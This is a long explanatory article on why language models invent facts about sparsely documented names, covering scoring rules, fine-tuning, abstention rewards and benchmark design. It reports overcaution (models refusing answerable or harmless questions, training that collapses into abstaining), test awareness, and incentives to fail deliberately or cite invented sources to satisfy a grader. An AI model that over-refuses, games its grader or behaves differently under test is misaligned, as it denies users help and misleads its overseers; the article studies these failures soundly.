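The proof assumes that each question has one right answer, that the answers are random and unrelated, and that there is only one way to write each. It also assumes that the training text is free of errors and that users ask the same mixture of questions. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail. More training text may not reduce errors much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows.

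The bound does not show that assistants must invent facts. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never invents anything, but it is badly calibrated in the sense above, so δ is large and the bound does not require any invented facts. Training after the base-model stage can also reduce invention while making calibration worse. The bound also does not explain invented facts about things that the training text mentions repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala give references to published articles as an example, and suggest that a model's limited capacity may be the cause.

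No text gives the founding date of Tolley & Marsh, so it is not a one-off fact. The bound applies to firms whose dates do appear somewhere, and a base model learns from those dates to put a year after "was founded in". *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala define a fact as a statement that the source of the training text could produce, whether or not it is true. By that definition, any founding year given for Tolley & Marsh is an invention, even if it happens to be correct.

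### A score that makes guessing costly

Later training could remove the habit of guessing, but the usual tests reward it. Under plain accuracy grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a founding year correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so always guessing gives the higher score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know".

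They propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's confidence is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering gives a better expected score only if this is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, and subtracting −ct from both sides leaves c > t. The table shows the expected scores for two models, one with low confidence in its guess at a founding year and one with fairly high confidence.

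| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 10% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its threshold, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. Without a stated threshold, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on an undisclosed penalty. (Their paper gives the penalty for a threshold of t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

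### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

The second stage usually begins with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to sample questions. Suppose one sample gives the founding date of a firm the model has never encountered. The model may learn the date, but it may also learn to supply a date even when it doesn't know one. The AI researcher John Schulman offered this explanation in 2023. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on new facts began to get questions wrong that they had previously got right, which seemed consistent with Schulman's explanation.

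Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced that result and looked for the cause. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't, and held out another set it could already recall. Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they trained it only on facts it could already recall, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%.

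Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which countries some invented places were in, and its accuracy on known facts fell more when the places' names resembled those of real cities. This suggests the model wasn't simply learning to guess, since any new fact should then do similar damage. Some places had names like "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million facts about city-like names lowered accuracy by 39 points, while the random codes never lowered it by more than about 4. With 10,000 facts, city-like names lowered it by 10.3 points. Replacing one piece of each name with random characters reduced the drop to 7.2 points, and replacing two reduced it to 3.8.

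Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfere with old ones stored in a similar way. Names that look alike have similar vectors inside the model, so teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also changes what it associates with Milan:

change for Milan = (push towards "Greece") × (overlap between the vectors for Bergadena and Milan)

After enough of these pushes, "Greece" scores higher than "Italy" and the model gets Milan wrong. This is good evidence about facts the model used to know, but weaker evidence about bare names, because the experiments did not measure whether the model also guessed more often about names it had never known. Schulman's explanation could still be right for those names.

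The remedy depends on whether the model needs the new facts. If it doesn't, developers can update only the attention layers, which move information between words. The model then learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. If it does need them, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They first train the model briefly on facts it knows and freeze a copy of it as a "teacher". They then train on the full set with a combined loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

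loss = error on the training answers + difference from the teacher's probabilities

The second term discourages changes that the new facts don't require. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. With 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, the method also reduced the loss of factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7.

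Someone preparing training samples about bare names should therefore be careful with invented names. If interference affects other kinds of answer too, teaching a model to reply "I don't know" about hundreds of made-up Victorian firms could make it more likely to give the same reply about real firms with similar names. Kaplan and colleagues did not test this.

### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning has the model write several answers to each question, scores them with a grader, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, so it doesn't need a sample answer to copy. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. Under this scoring, an answer that abstains beats one that invents a date. If only right answers earned points, the two would tie and the model would learn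 nothing from comparing them.

In one study, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions called CRAG. When the model answered from its weights alone, training cut wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, while right answers fell from 40.1% to 38.7%. With retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the trained model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time. Although these questions have answers, they are the closest in the study to questions about entities that exist only as names.

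The size of the reward for abstaining matters. When Wei and colleagues raised it to 0.5, wrong answers fell further, to 15.8%, but abstentions rose from 24.0% to 33.7%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the size of this reward controls the balance between accuracy and error.

For models that can search, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. The reward is 1 − p, less an adjustment that corrects for too many or too few refusals, where p is the probability that an earlier version of the model would answer correctly. If p = 0.1, the model gets about 0.9 for abstaining and 0.1 on average for answering. This suits assistants that look names up, because p should be very low when a search finds only a directory entry.

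### When the model stops answering

A model can also avoid wrong answers by refusing to discuss things it knows. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared several training methods on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to abstain if unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
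| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" for uncertain questions | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| Fixed scores of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Fine-tuning on "I don't know" did the most harm to the model's performance on questions it could answer. On a multiple-choice science test it had not been trained on, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. The model had apparently learned to refuse to answer questions in general.

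KARL changes the reward according to what the model can do at that moment. The model loses a point for abstaining if at least one of its sampled answers to the question is right, and gains a point if none is. For the first part of training, half of the questions reward only right answers, so that the model doesn't settle into abstaining before it has tested what it can recall. After training, it gives more right answers than before and far fewer wrong ones. However, the model trained only to be right got 56.3%, so KARL's caution means about 14 fewer right answers per 100 questions.

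It is also risky to treat one right answer as proof of knowledge when the answer is easy to guess. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing a firm's founding year, it has a 34% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts. KARL would then penalise the model for abstaining, even though it had only guessed the year by luck.

Gao and colleagues call the extreme case the "abstention trap". Early in training, a group of sampled answers often contains wrong answers and abstentions but no right ones, so abstaining keeps getting the highest score. With small batches of questions, the fixed scores led the model to abstain on every question. All its answers then earned the same score, so it had nothing left to learn from.

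Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the model may not recover. Reinforcement learning usually includes an anchor, a penalty for moving far from the original model, which should pull the model back towards answering. But the effects of both the reward and the anchor are multiplied by P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. This factor falls from 0.25 when P is 50% to about 0.001 when P is 0.1%, making both effects about 250 times weaker. The analysis suggests that the anchor would keep working if it measured the difference in the opposite direction, from the original model to the new one, as Kaplan and colleagues do in self-distillation.

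Che and colleagues deliberately trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of questions where answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 questions that it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. A larger model also stopped answering and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. Wei and colleagues saw no such collapse, possibly because answering gained points on average in their setup. Before training, their model with retrieval gave more right answers than wrong ones. But questions about bare names lower the average score for answering, because every specific answer to them loses points.

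Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer during training and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The developer then suppresses answers with low confidence when people use the model. The training reward is

2 × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is also 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term makes honest confidence the best policy, but it isn't enough alone. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 would average 0.79 from that part of the reward. It could earn a full 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0. With the points for right answers added, honest effort averages 1.39 and deliberate failure still earns 1.

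In the small model, this raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and the share of answers that passed the threshold from 47% to about 80%. The confidence came from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

### "I don't know" or "the record doesn't say"

Most of these rewards treat all abstentions alike. Suppose a model has found the 1887 directory entry and a user asks when Tolley & Marsh was founded. The table applies three of the scoring schemes to this case, assuming the grader marks any specific year as wrong. The last column follows *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), which also rewards the model for explaining what is missing.

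| Answer | Wei and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was founded in 1862." | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "There was no such firm." | 0 or −1, depending on the grader | 1 or −1, depending on the grader | 0 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know. An 1887 directory lists the firm but gives no founding date." | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The schemes in the first two columns give a model no incentive to mention the directory. A lenient grader might even accept a false denial as an abstention. Only the scheme in the last column scores the most useful answer highest.

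Liang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, first on sample answers and then with rewards. Some of the questions had no answer because they lacked a necessary detail, such as a maths problem that asks for x² + y but never defines y. On a test that mixed such questions with answerable ones, the model abstained and correctly explained why on 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. Refusals of answerable questions rose only slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%. Without a penalty for these refusals during training, they reached 36.2%.

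The reward for explanations accounts for only part of the improvement. Five examples in the prompt raised the untrained model from 0.6% to 44.4%, so it mostly needed to be shown what kind of answer to give. When Liang and colleagues trained the model without the extra reward, it still reached 50.2%. Sample answers mattered more, since the model reached only 8.5% without them.

These results suggest that a model can learn to explain a gap in the record, but they don't test this on bare names. The gap in the maths problem is visible in the question, whereas with Tolley & Marsh the model has to detect that a source contains the name but not the date. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reviews several studies of rewards for abstaining, including those by Wei and Liang and their colleagues, and finds that they all rely on missing premises, checkable answers or the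 limits of a model's abilities.

Bare names have one advantage as training material. Yona and colleagues warn that fixed training examples that express uncertainty go out of date, because "I don't know" becomes false once the model learns the fact. But "The directory entry gives no founding date" remains true whatever the model learns. A developer could put the entry in the prompt and reward answers that report it accurately. The developer would also need to pair each bare name with a contrasting case, such as a similar firm whose entry gives a date, so that a model that refused every question about Victorian firms would lose points.

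The grader must also compare the answer with the entry. Otherwise a model could get full marks for "An 1887 directory lists the firm but gives no founding date" without having seen any directory, and it would learn to invent sources instead of dates.

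## Testing a model on bare names

A developer who has trained a model to report what a source leaves out needs to test it on new names. Most existing tests use fabricated names. A program can generate thousands of these in minutes, but someone has to look up each bare name to confirm that the record contains nothing else about its bearer. Tests on fabricated names can show how often a model invents facts and which questions prompt it to do so, but not whether it describes a bare name correctly.

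### How PhantomBench works

Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench contains 62,411 fabricated names. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are names of events, creative works and places. Jung and Gonen left out people's names for privacy reasons, so the results don't cover names like those on a contributor list.

To make a term, the program replaces half the words in a real one with words from other real terms or with blends such as "entermolecule", from "enteric" and "macromolecule". "Nuclear chemistry" can become "entermolecule chemistry". To name an event, the program joins a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a rarer word from the same category, such as "Wagner". It then searches a huge text collection for the result in four styles of capitalisation and discards any name it finds. Because it searches only for exact matches, it could miss a real thing that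 people refer to in slightly different words.

Jung and Gonen asked six small open-weight models four kinds of question about every name. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each answer as abstaining or treating the name as real.

| Question | Average invention rate |
|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 16.2% |
| When did it happen or begin? | 22.0% |
| Where did it happen or begin? | 28.7% |
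| What does it mean or refer to? | 33.4% |

The first question raises the possibility that the thing does not exist, while the others presuppose that it does. The averages hide large differences between models. Google's Gemma 3 12B invented answers 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%. Llama's low rate probably comes partly from general caution, since it also abstained relatively often on common, real concepts.

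Jung and Gonen tested more models on smaller sets of names. These are the invention rates for 1,200 names of events, works and places:

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 34% | 37% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
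| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 24% | 16% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |

The two Gemini models, which Google released in 2025, did worse than several small open models. In the Qwen 3 family, models generally invented less as they grew from 1.7 to 14 billion weights, but invention rose sharply at 32 billion. The larger Llama model also invented more than the smaller one. Two families are too few to support a general rule about size, but a developer can't assume that a bigger model will be safer.

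Models that reason before answering, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, rarely said a name was real when asked directly, but they often invented a date or place for it. When GPT-OSS was raised from low to medium reasoning, the share of completed answers that invented a place for these names fell from 80% to 68%. This may not be a real improvement, because at medium reasoning the model reached its length limit on almost half of the place questions, and how it would have answered them is unknown.

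Specialist training had mixed effects. Google's medical model MedGemma invented answers about fabricated medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for a general model. But the legal model SaulLM invented answers about fabricated legal terms 90% of the time, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

Even an abstention can contain invented facts. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. In 11 of those 23 (17.2% of the 64), at least one claim was false or described something that doesn't exist. In one answer, Qwen 3 8B rightly doubted that there had been a "Delta Air train crash", but then described a Delta plane grounded by a train derailment in 2017, an incident it apparently made up. The invention rate misses these errors because it counts the whole answer as an abstention.

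### Whether any information about a made-up name is invented

Jung and Gonen assume that any information about a nonexistent thing is a hallucination by definition. One of their terms, "levamisole dermatitis", shows why this is too strict. Levamisole is a real drug for parasitic worms, and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. A doctor who had never seen the phrase could explain that it would mean skin inflammation caused by levamisole. This explanation would be correct even if nobody had ever had the condition. However, the doctor couldn't tell from the words alone when somebody first described it.

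Jung and Gonen's scoring is more lenient than their premise. The judge accepts an answer as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty, and a more detailed version of its instructions also counts guessing from the parts of a name. So "The name suggests skin inflammation caused by levamisole, but I don't know it as an established term" should pass. The same explanation without the caveat would count as an invention, which seems harsh for a compound whose parts make its meaning clear. The 33.4% figure for meaning therefore probably overstates how often the models invented facts, though Jung and Gonen don't report how many answers were explanations of this kind.

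Questions about places have a similar weakness, because a name like the fabricated "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" suggests the location. Dates are a better test because a name rarely reveals one. Gemma 3 12B invented dates for 77% of the names, so most of its errors can't be sensible readings of compound terms. Llama 3.1 8B invented dates for only 1.4% of the names but meanings for 13.8%, so many of the meanings counted as inventions may have been explanations of the words.

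Srinivas and colleagues propose that a model respond to an unknown name with a less specific true statement instead of a refusal. This works for Tolley & Marsh, since "a firm of rope-makers" is true if the directory is right. It doesn't work for "Battle for Wagner", because even "it was a battle" is false if there was no battle. A test of bare names therefore can't reuse PhantomBench's premise, because that would penalize a model for repeating the firm's trade from the directory.

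### Rating knowledge and answering questions

A test of invented bacteria appears to give a much more encouraging result. Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, asked 57 models about 200 fabricated names. They made 50 names in each of four ways:

- two English words, such as "Blue Apple"
- two Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum"
- a real genus with an invented species, such as *Escherichia phantasmus*
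- an invented genus with a real species name, such as *Pseudobacterium coli*

The models only rated their own knowledge of each bacterium as limited, intermediate or extensive, though two of the three versions of the question also let them choose "NA" for no information. The leading models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of cases, while the weakest did so in about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a false claim, the range widens to 0.5–92%.

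A rating of "limited" is hard to interpret because, in the version without "NA", a model that knows nothing has to choose it or refuse to rate itself. Münch and colleagues give 3 points for "NA" or a refusal, 2 for "limited", 1 for "intermediate" and 0 for "extensive". A model that honestly picked the lowest available rating each time would average (2 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2.67 instead of the maximum 3. "Limited" may also be accurate for *Escherichia phantasmus*, since *Escherichia* is a real genus of rod-shaped gut bacteria.

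A model can rate its knowledge correctly and still invent facts when someone asks for them. GPT-OSS 20B accepted only 5% of PhantomBench's events, works and places as real, yet gave a location for 80% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 3% of the fabricated terms as real but gave a meaning for 35%. A self-rating asks for no facts and includes "no information" as a choice. "Where was the festival held?" asks for a fact without offering that choice, and the most likely next words are the name of a city. The mismatch can also go the other way, as when a model chooses "NA" for levamisole dermatitis and then explains the phrase sensibly.

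*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of methods for changing a model's beliefs, first checked whether Llama 3.3 70B could tell real things from fictional and made-up ones, such as the invented company "Delvary Systems". The model succeeded for all but 5 of 156 candidates, and 4 of the 5 failures were made-up names. This shows that the model can usually tell whether a thing is real, but not what it would do if a user asked when Delvary Systems was founded.

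Münch and colleagues also compared models' ratings of their own knowledge of thousands of real bacterial species with the number of Google results for each species. A model does well if it gives higher ratings to species with more results. But Li and Shi found that models' reports of their own knowledge mostly reflect how famous the subject is, so a model could do well even if its ratings don't reflect which species it can describe. Anyone testing an assistant for invented facts therefore needs to ask ordinary questions and read the answers.

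### Which facts models invent most

Founding dates are among the riskiest facts to ask for. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on factual questions that ranged from easy to very obscure. The models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years but to fewer than 1% of those about capitals. Li's explanation is that a model that doesn't refuse can answer with any plausible four-digit number. Capitals are probably also better known, which would explain some of the gap.

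Models recall names better than years, especially for famous things. For things with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 73% of questions whose answer was a name and 47% of those whose answer was a year. For things with five pages or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li points out that every mention of a famous bridge repeats its name, but few include the date it opened.

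How often a model guesses depends heavily on its training. When GPT-4.1 didn't answer an obscure question correctly, 98–99% of the time it gave a wrong answer rather than refusing. The smaller GPT-5 models did so only 3–4% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%. But a model may also refuse questions it could answer. On one set of obscure questions, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the time and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 15%. Sonnet 4's overall score was 51.1%, down from 72.6% for 3.7 Sonnet. Li thinks most of this drop reflects a greater tendency to refuse, though the test can't prove that Sonnet 4 still knew the answers.

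Some facts are easy to invent because a model can compute a plausible answer from any name. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, studied 15 relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country. Inside a model, both the landmark and the country are vectors. If s is the landmark's vector and o is the country's, the researchers looked for one calculation that gets from s to o for every landmark:

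ô = Ws + b

Here ô is the predicted country vector, and W and b are fixed numbers that the researchers fitted to real examples. They then measured how much the calculation helped on examples they had held back:

linearity = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a landmark's vector has a cosine of 0.03 with its country's vector and the calculation raises this to 0.97, the improvement is 0.94, which was the average for landmarks and countries in one of the printed examples. The average improvement for companies and their chief executives was only 0.62, because no single rule leads from a company's name to the person who runs it.

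Lu and colleagues then asked four small models about 200 made-up subjects for each relation. The more linear the relation, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. One model placed the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States. A calculation that maps landmarks to countries works on any landmark-like name, so the model can name a country without having learned anything about the hall. The correlation was 0.90 in a model with 24 billion weights and 0.58 in one with 123 billion.

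The evidence doesn't show that linearity causes the inventions. Fifteen relations are a small sample, and linear relations may also have fewer or more predictable answers, such as a short list of countries. Lu and colleagues checked for this and still found a link, but accept that they can't fully separate the two explanations. They didn't test founding years, so their result doesn't explain Li's.

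When the same models gave wrong answers about real subjects, the errors were more plausible for the more linear relations. For example, a model might credit a product to the wrong company, but one that was a real manufacturer. These errors are harder for a reader to notice. A test should therefore cover several kinds of fact and report an invention rate for each, since an average would depend on how many questions were about countries and how many were about chief executives.

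### Software packages that do not exist

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, and others named a package (ready-made code that other people have published) or feature that didn't exist. The models wrote code based on something false or nonexistent for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. In most of the remaining cases they found a valid way to help, such as correcting a misspelled name.

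One request mentioned "dotenv-vault-lite", a made-up JavaScript package. Sixteen of the 17 models treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, explained how to install the package, listed its options and added a security tip. Across all requests that named a made-up package for npm, the main JavaScript registry, models wrote code for the package 94% of the time. When the name was a misspelling of a real package, only 14% of answers were wrong. Models seem to check a name when it has an obvious flaw, but not when it is well formed.

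Size helped much more with impossible tasks than with made-up names. The error rate on theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% in the group of smallest models to 32% in the group of largest models, while the error rate on plausible names for packages and features fell only from 88% to 61%. This makes sense, because a model can learn a theorem and apply it to new requests, but it can't use a theorem to determine whether someone has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite".

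Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 requests that the models could fulfil, most of them by slightly changing an impossible one, such as by replacing the made-up package with a real one. The models wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 times, so they weren't already refusing too much. This control is also useful for testing bare names, because it can expose a model that has simply learned to refuse questions about unfamiliar names.

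The wording of a request affected the error rate, which was 64% when the request asked for an example for internal documentation and 44% when it began "Quick question". Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%. A developer who tests only a few names could therefore get a misleading result from the choice of names alone.

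It is easier to check whether a package exists than whether a Victorian firm did, because npm keeps a complete list of the packages it distributes. If a name isn't on the list, an assistant can justifiably tell the user that npm has no package of that name. But this answer can quickly go out of date, because attackers look for names that models tend to invent and publish harmful code under them. An invented name may also match a real package by coincidence. The model MiniMax-M2.7 recommended "pywfm" for reading oscilloscope files, but the package with that name does something unrelated.

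### Evidence on newer models

The Gemini 2.5 results are now old, and there is less evidence about models released since the middle of 2026. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. In Wang and Song's October experiment, newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still claimed to recognise some made-up names, but those self-reports don't measure how often the models would have invented a biography.

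Li's test includes two of the newer models. Claude Fable 5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 68.2%. These scores measure how much a model recalls and count a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so they don't give an invention rate either.

Newer models also raise two practical problems for testers. The first is that they may recognise a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. This has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far, but a list of odd names followed by identical questions would be easy to recognise as a test. The second is that safety filters can block harmless questions. *A calibration benchmark for LLM beliefs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an attempt to test Claude Fable 5 on the classification of living things, which the model refused, giving "biosafety"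 as the reason. Such a refusal doesn't show what the model knows, so testers should count it separately from abstentions.

### Why rare names cannot stand in for bare ones

Jung and Gonen argue that fabricated names can stand in for rare real ones. They compared abstention rates in 64 settings, combining eight models, four kinds of question and two sets of names. Rates for fabricated names correlated at 0.755 with rates for rare names, but only at 0.322 with rates for common names. This is good evidence that models without search react similarly to both kinds of unfamiliar name, though the rates themselves may differ. If a model abstained on 20%, 40% and 60% of fabricated names in three settings, and on 10%, 20% and 30% of rare ones, the correlation would be 1.

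A tester can't simply use rare names in place of bare ones, because rarity depends on how often a name appears, while bareness depends on what the sources contain about its bearer. Jung and Gonen call a name rare if it appears at most 15 times in their text collection. A firm with a rare name could still be well documented if one of those appearances is in a full history of the firm. An engineer's name that appears only on a contributor list is bare, but it isn't rare if hundreds of websites have copied the list.

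Treating obscure real names as bare can penalize correct answers. Suppose a test contains 100 rare firms and a model correctly recalls the founding dates of 20. If the tester treats the firms as bare, those 20 correct answers count as inventions, and a model that abstains on all 100 gets a perfect score. The tester can't easily avoid this by choosing firms the model has never encountered, because nobody can establish which obscure names its training text contained. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses made-up names instead of obscure real ones for this reason.

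Search widens the difference between the two kinds of name. A good search for a rare documented firm finds the date, which the assistant should give. A search for a bare name finds the directory entry, and the assistant should explain that the entry gives no date. Fabricated names don't test whether it does this either, because a search for them normally finds nothing.

### A test with three groups

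A better test would include documented, bare and fabricated names. The hardest part is proving that a name is bare, since a founding date could be in an archive that nobody has checked. A tester can avoid this problem by letting the model search only a fixed collection of documents, such as old directories, newspapers and company histories. The right answers then depend on the collection, which the tester can check completely.

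With 100 firms in each group, the collection would contain:

- for each documented firm, a directory entry and a page that gives its founding date
- for each bare name, a directory entry but no date
- for each fabricated name, nothing

The groups should otherwise be as similar as possible. If the documented firms were all famous and the others obscure, a model could pass by responding to familiarity alone. The firms should come from the same trades and decades, and the questions should differ only in the name, as in Itai and colleagues' matched pairs. A tester could also ask about the same documented firm twice, once with the page that gives its date and once without it. Any difference between the two answers would come from the page, provided the model didn't already know the date.

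Fabricated names need careful screening. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* describes a program that builds names letter by letter, based on which letters tend to follow each other in real names, and then checks them against specialist databases. For firms, combining surnames from the directories would be simpler, but the tester must also search for variants such as "Marsh & Tolley". This method is unsuitable for people. Lu and colleagues' test includes a made-up person called Emily Brown, a name that many real people have. Their check of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged only 5 of 3,000 questions, because most people have no entry in either.

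Each firm should come up in several questions, including whether any record of it exists, what it did and when it was founded. Some should be direct questions and others routine tasks, such as writing a museum label, because Dasu and colleagues found that routine requests produce more errors. A measured invention rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 100 names per group, and about 3 with 400.

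Results from existing tests are hard to compare because the tests use different scoring rules. If a model answers, "I'm not sure, but it may have been founded in 1862," PhantomBench's judge could accept this as an abstention, while Lu and colleagues' judge would call it a hallucination. The stricter rule is better for bare names because nothing in the collection supports 1862, but the tester should count hedged inventions separately from confident ones. An inference that gives its basis, such as "the name suggests two partners", should not count as an invention.

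The judge should see the directory entry and check every claim in the answer, including claims in abstentions. People should also check a sample of the judge's decisions. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes a related test in which three models judged whether other models had challenged 100 nonsense questions, and the judges agreed only about 80% of the time.

### Scoring a cautious model and a selective one

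The following results are invented to show how the scoring works. Both models can search the collection, and the question is always "When was X founded?" The first model answers "I don't know" every time.

| Group and answer | Refuses everything | Answers selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Documented: gives the right date | 0 | 82 |
| Documented: gives a wrong date | 0 | 6 |
| Documented: gives no date | 100 | 12 |
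| Bare: reports the entry and the missing date | 0 | 76 |
| Bare: answers only "I don't know" | 100 | 10 |
| Bare: denies that the firm existed | 0 | 5 |
| Bare: invents a date | 0 | 9 |
| Fabricated: reports finding no source for the name | 0 | 90 |
| Fabricated: answers only "I don't know" | 100 | 6 |
| Fabricated: invents a date | 0 | 4 |

Three scores summarise these counts:

| Score | Refuses everything | Answers selectively |
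|---|---|---|
| Invention rate for bare and fabricated names | 0% | 13 of 200, or 6.5% |
| Over-refusal of documented names | 100% | 12% |
| Correct reporting of attestation for bare and fabricated names | 0% | 166 of 200, or 83% |

The first model would win on invention rate alone, although it never helps anyone. The penalty rule used in training gives one point for each right date and takes one off for each wrong or invented date. Under this rule, the selective model wins by 63 points to 0. But the rule gives no credit for telling the user about the directory, so the tester still needs the attestation score.

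The tester should also report the results for bare and fabricated names separately. In this example, the selective model invents dates for 9% of bare names but only 4% of fabricated ones, possibly because finding a directory entry makes it too confident. It also says that five real firms never existed. A test that used only fabricated names would miss this mistake, because "no such firm existed" would count as a correct answer. A model that gave that answer whenever it couldn't find a date would do perfectly on fabricated names and be wrong about all 100 bare ones.

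Over-refusal is harder to measure without search, because the model may not know the date it declines to give. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, therefore run the test twice. The model may refuse questions in the first run, but must answer those same questions in the second. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions about documented firms, get 54 right and refuse the other 40. When forced to answer those 40, the first model gets 4 right and the second gets 30, so the second over-refused far more.

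Common scores can't tell these models apart. One of them, the F-score, is 2c/(2 − r), where c is the share of all questions the model answered correctly in the first run and r is the share it refused. Both models score 2 × 0.54/(2 − 0.40) = 0.675. Pan and colleagues instead propose a Refusal Index, which measures whether a model is more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong:

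Refusal Index = correlation between the ranks of r_i and w_i

Here r_i is the probability that the model refuses question i, and w_i is the probability that it answers wrongly when it has to answer. The researchers can't measure these probabilities directly from two runs, so they estimate the correlation from the numbers of right and wrong answers among the refused and unrefused questions, assuming that the relationship between the two tendencies follows a normal distribution. In this example the index is about 0.95 for the first model and 0.35 for the second.

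The index was also fairly stable when Pan and colleagues used different instructions to make five models more or less cautious. On their normalised scale, it changed by an average of 0.18 in either direction, compared with 0.54 for the F-score. The index can't be calculated for a model that refuses everything, because there are no answered questions to compare with the refused ones. The second run should also leave out the bare names, since a model forced to give a date for Tolley & Marsh can only invent one.
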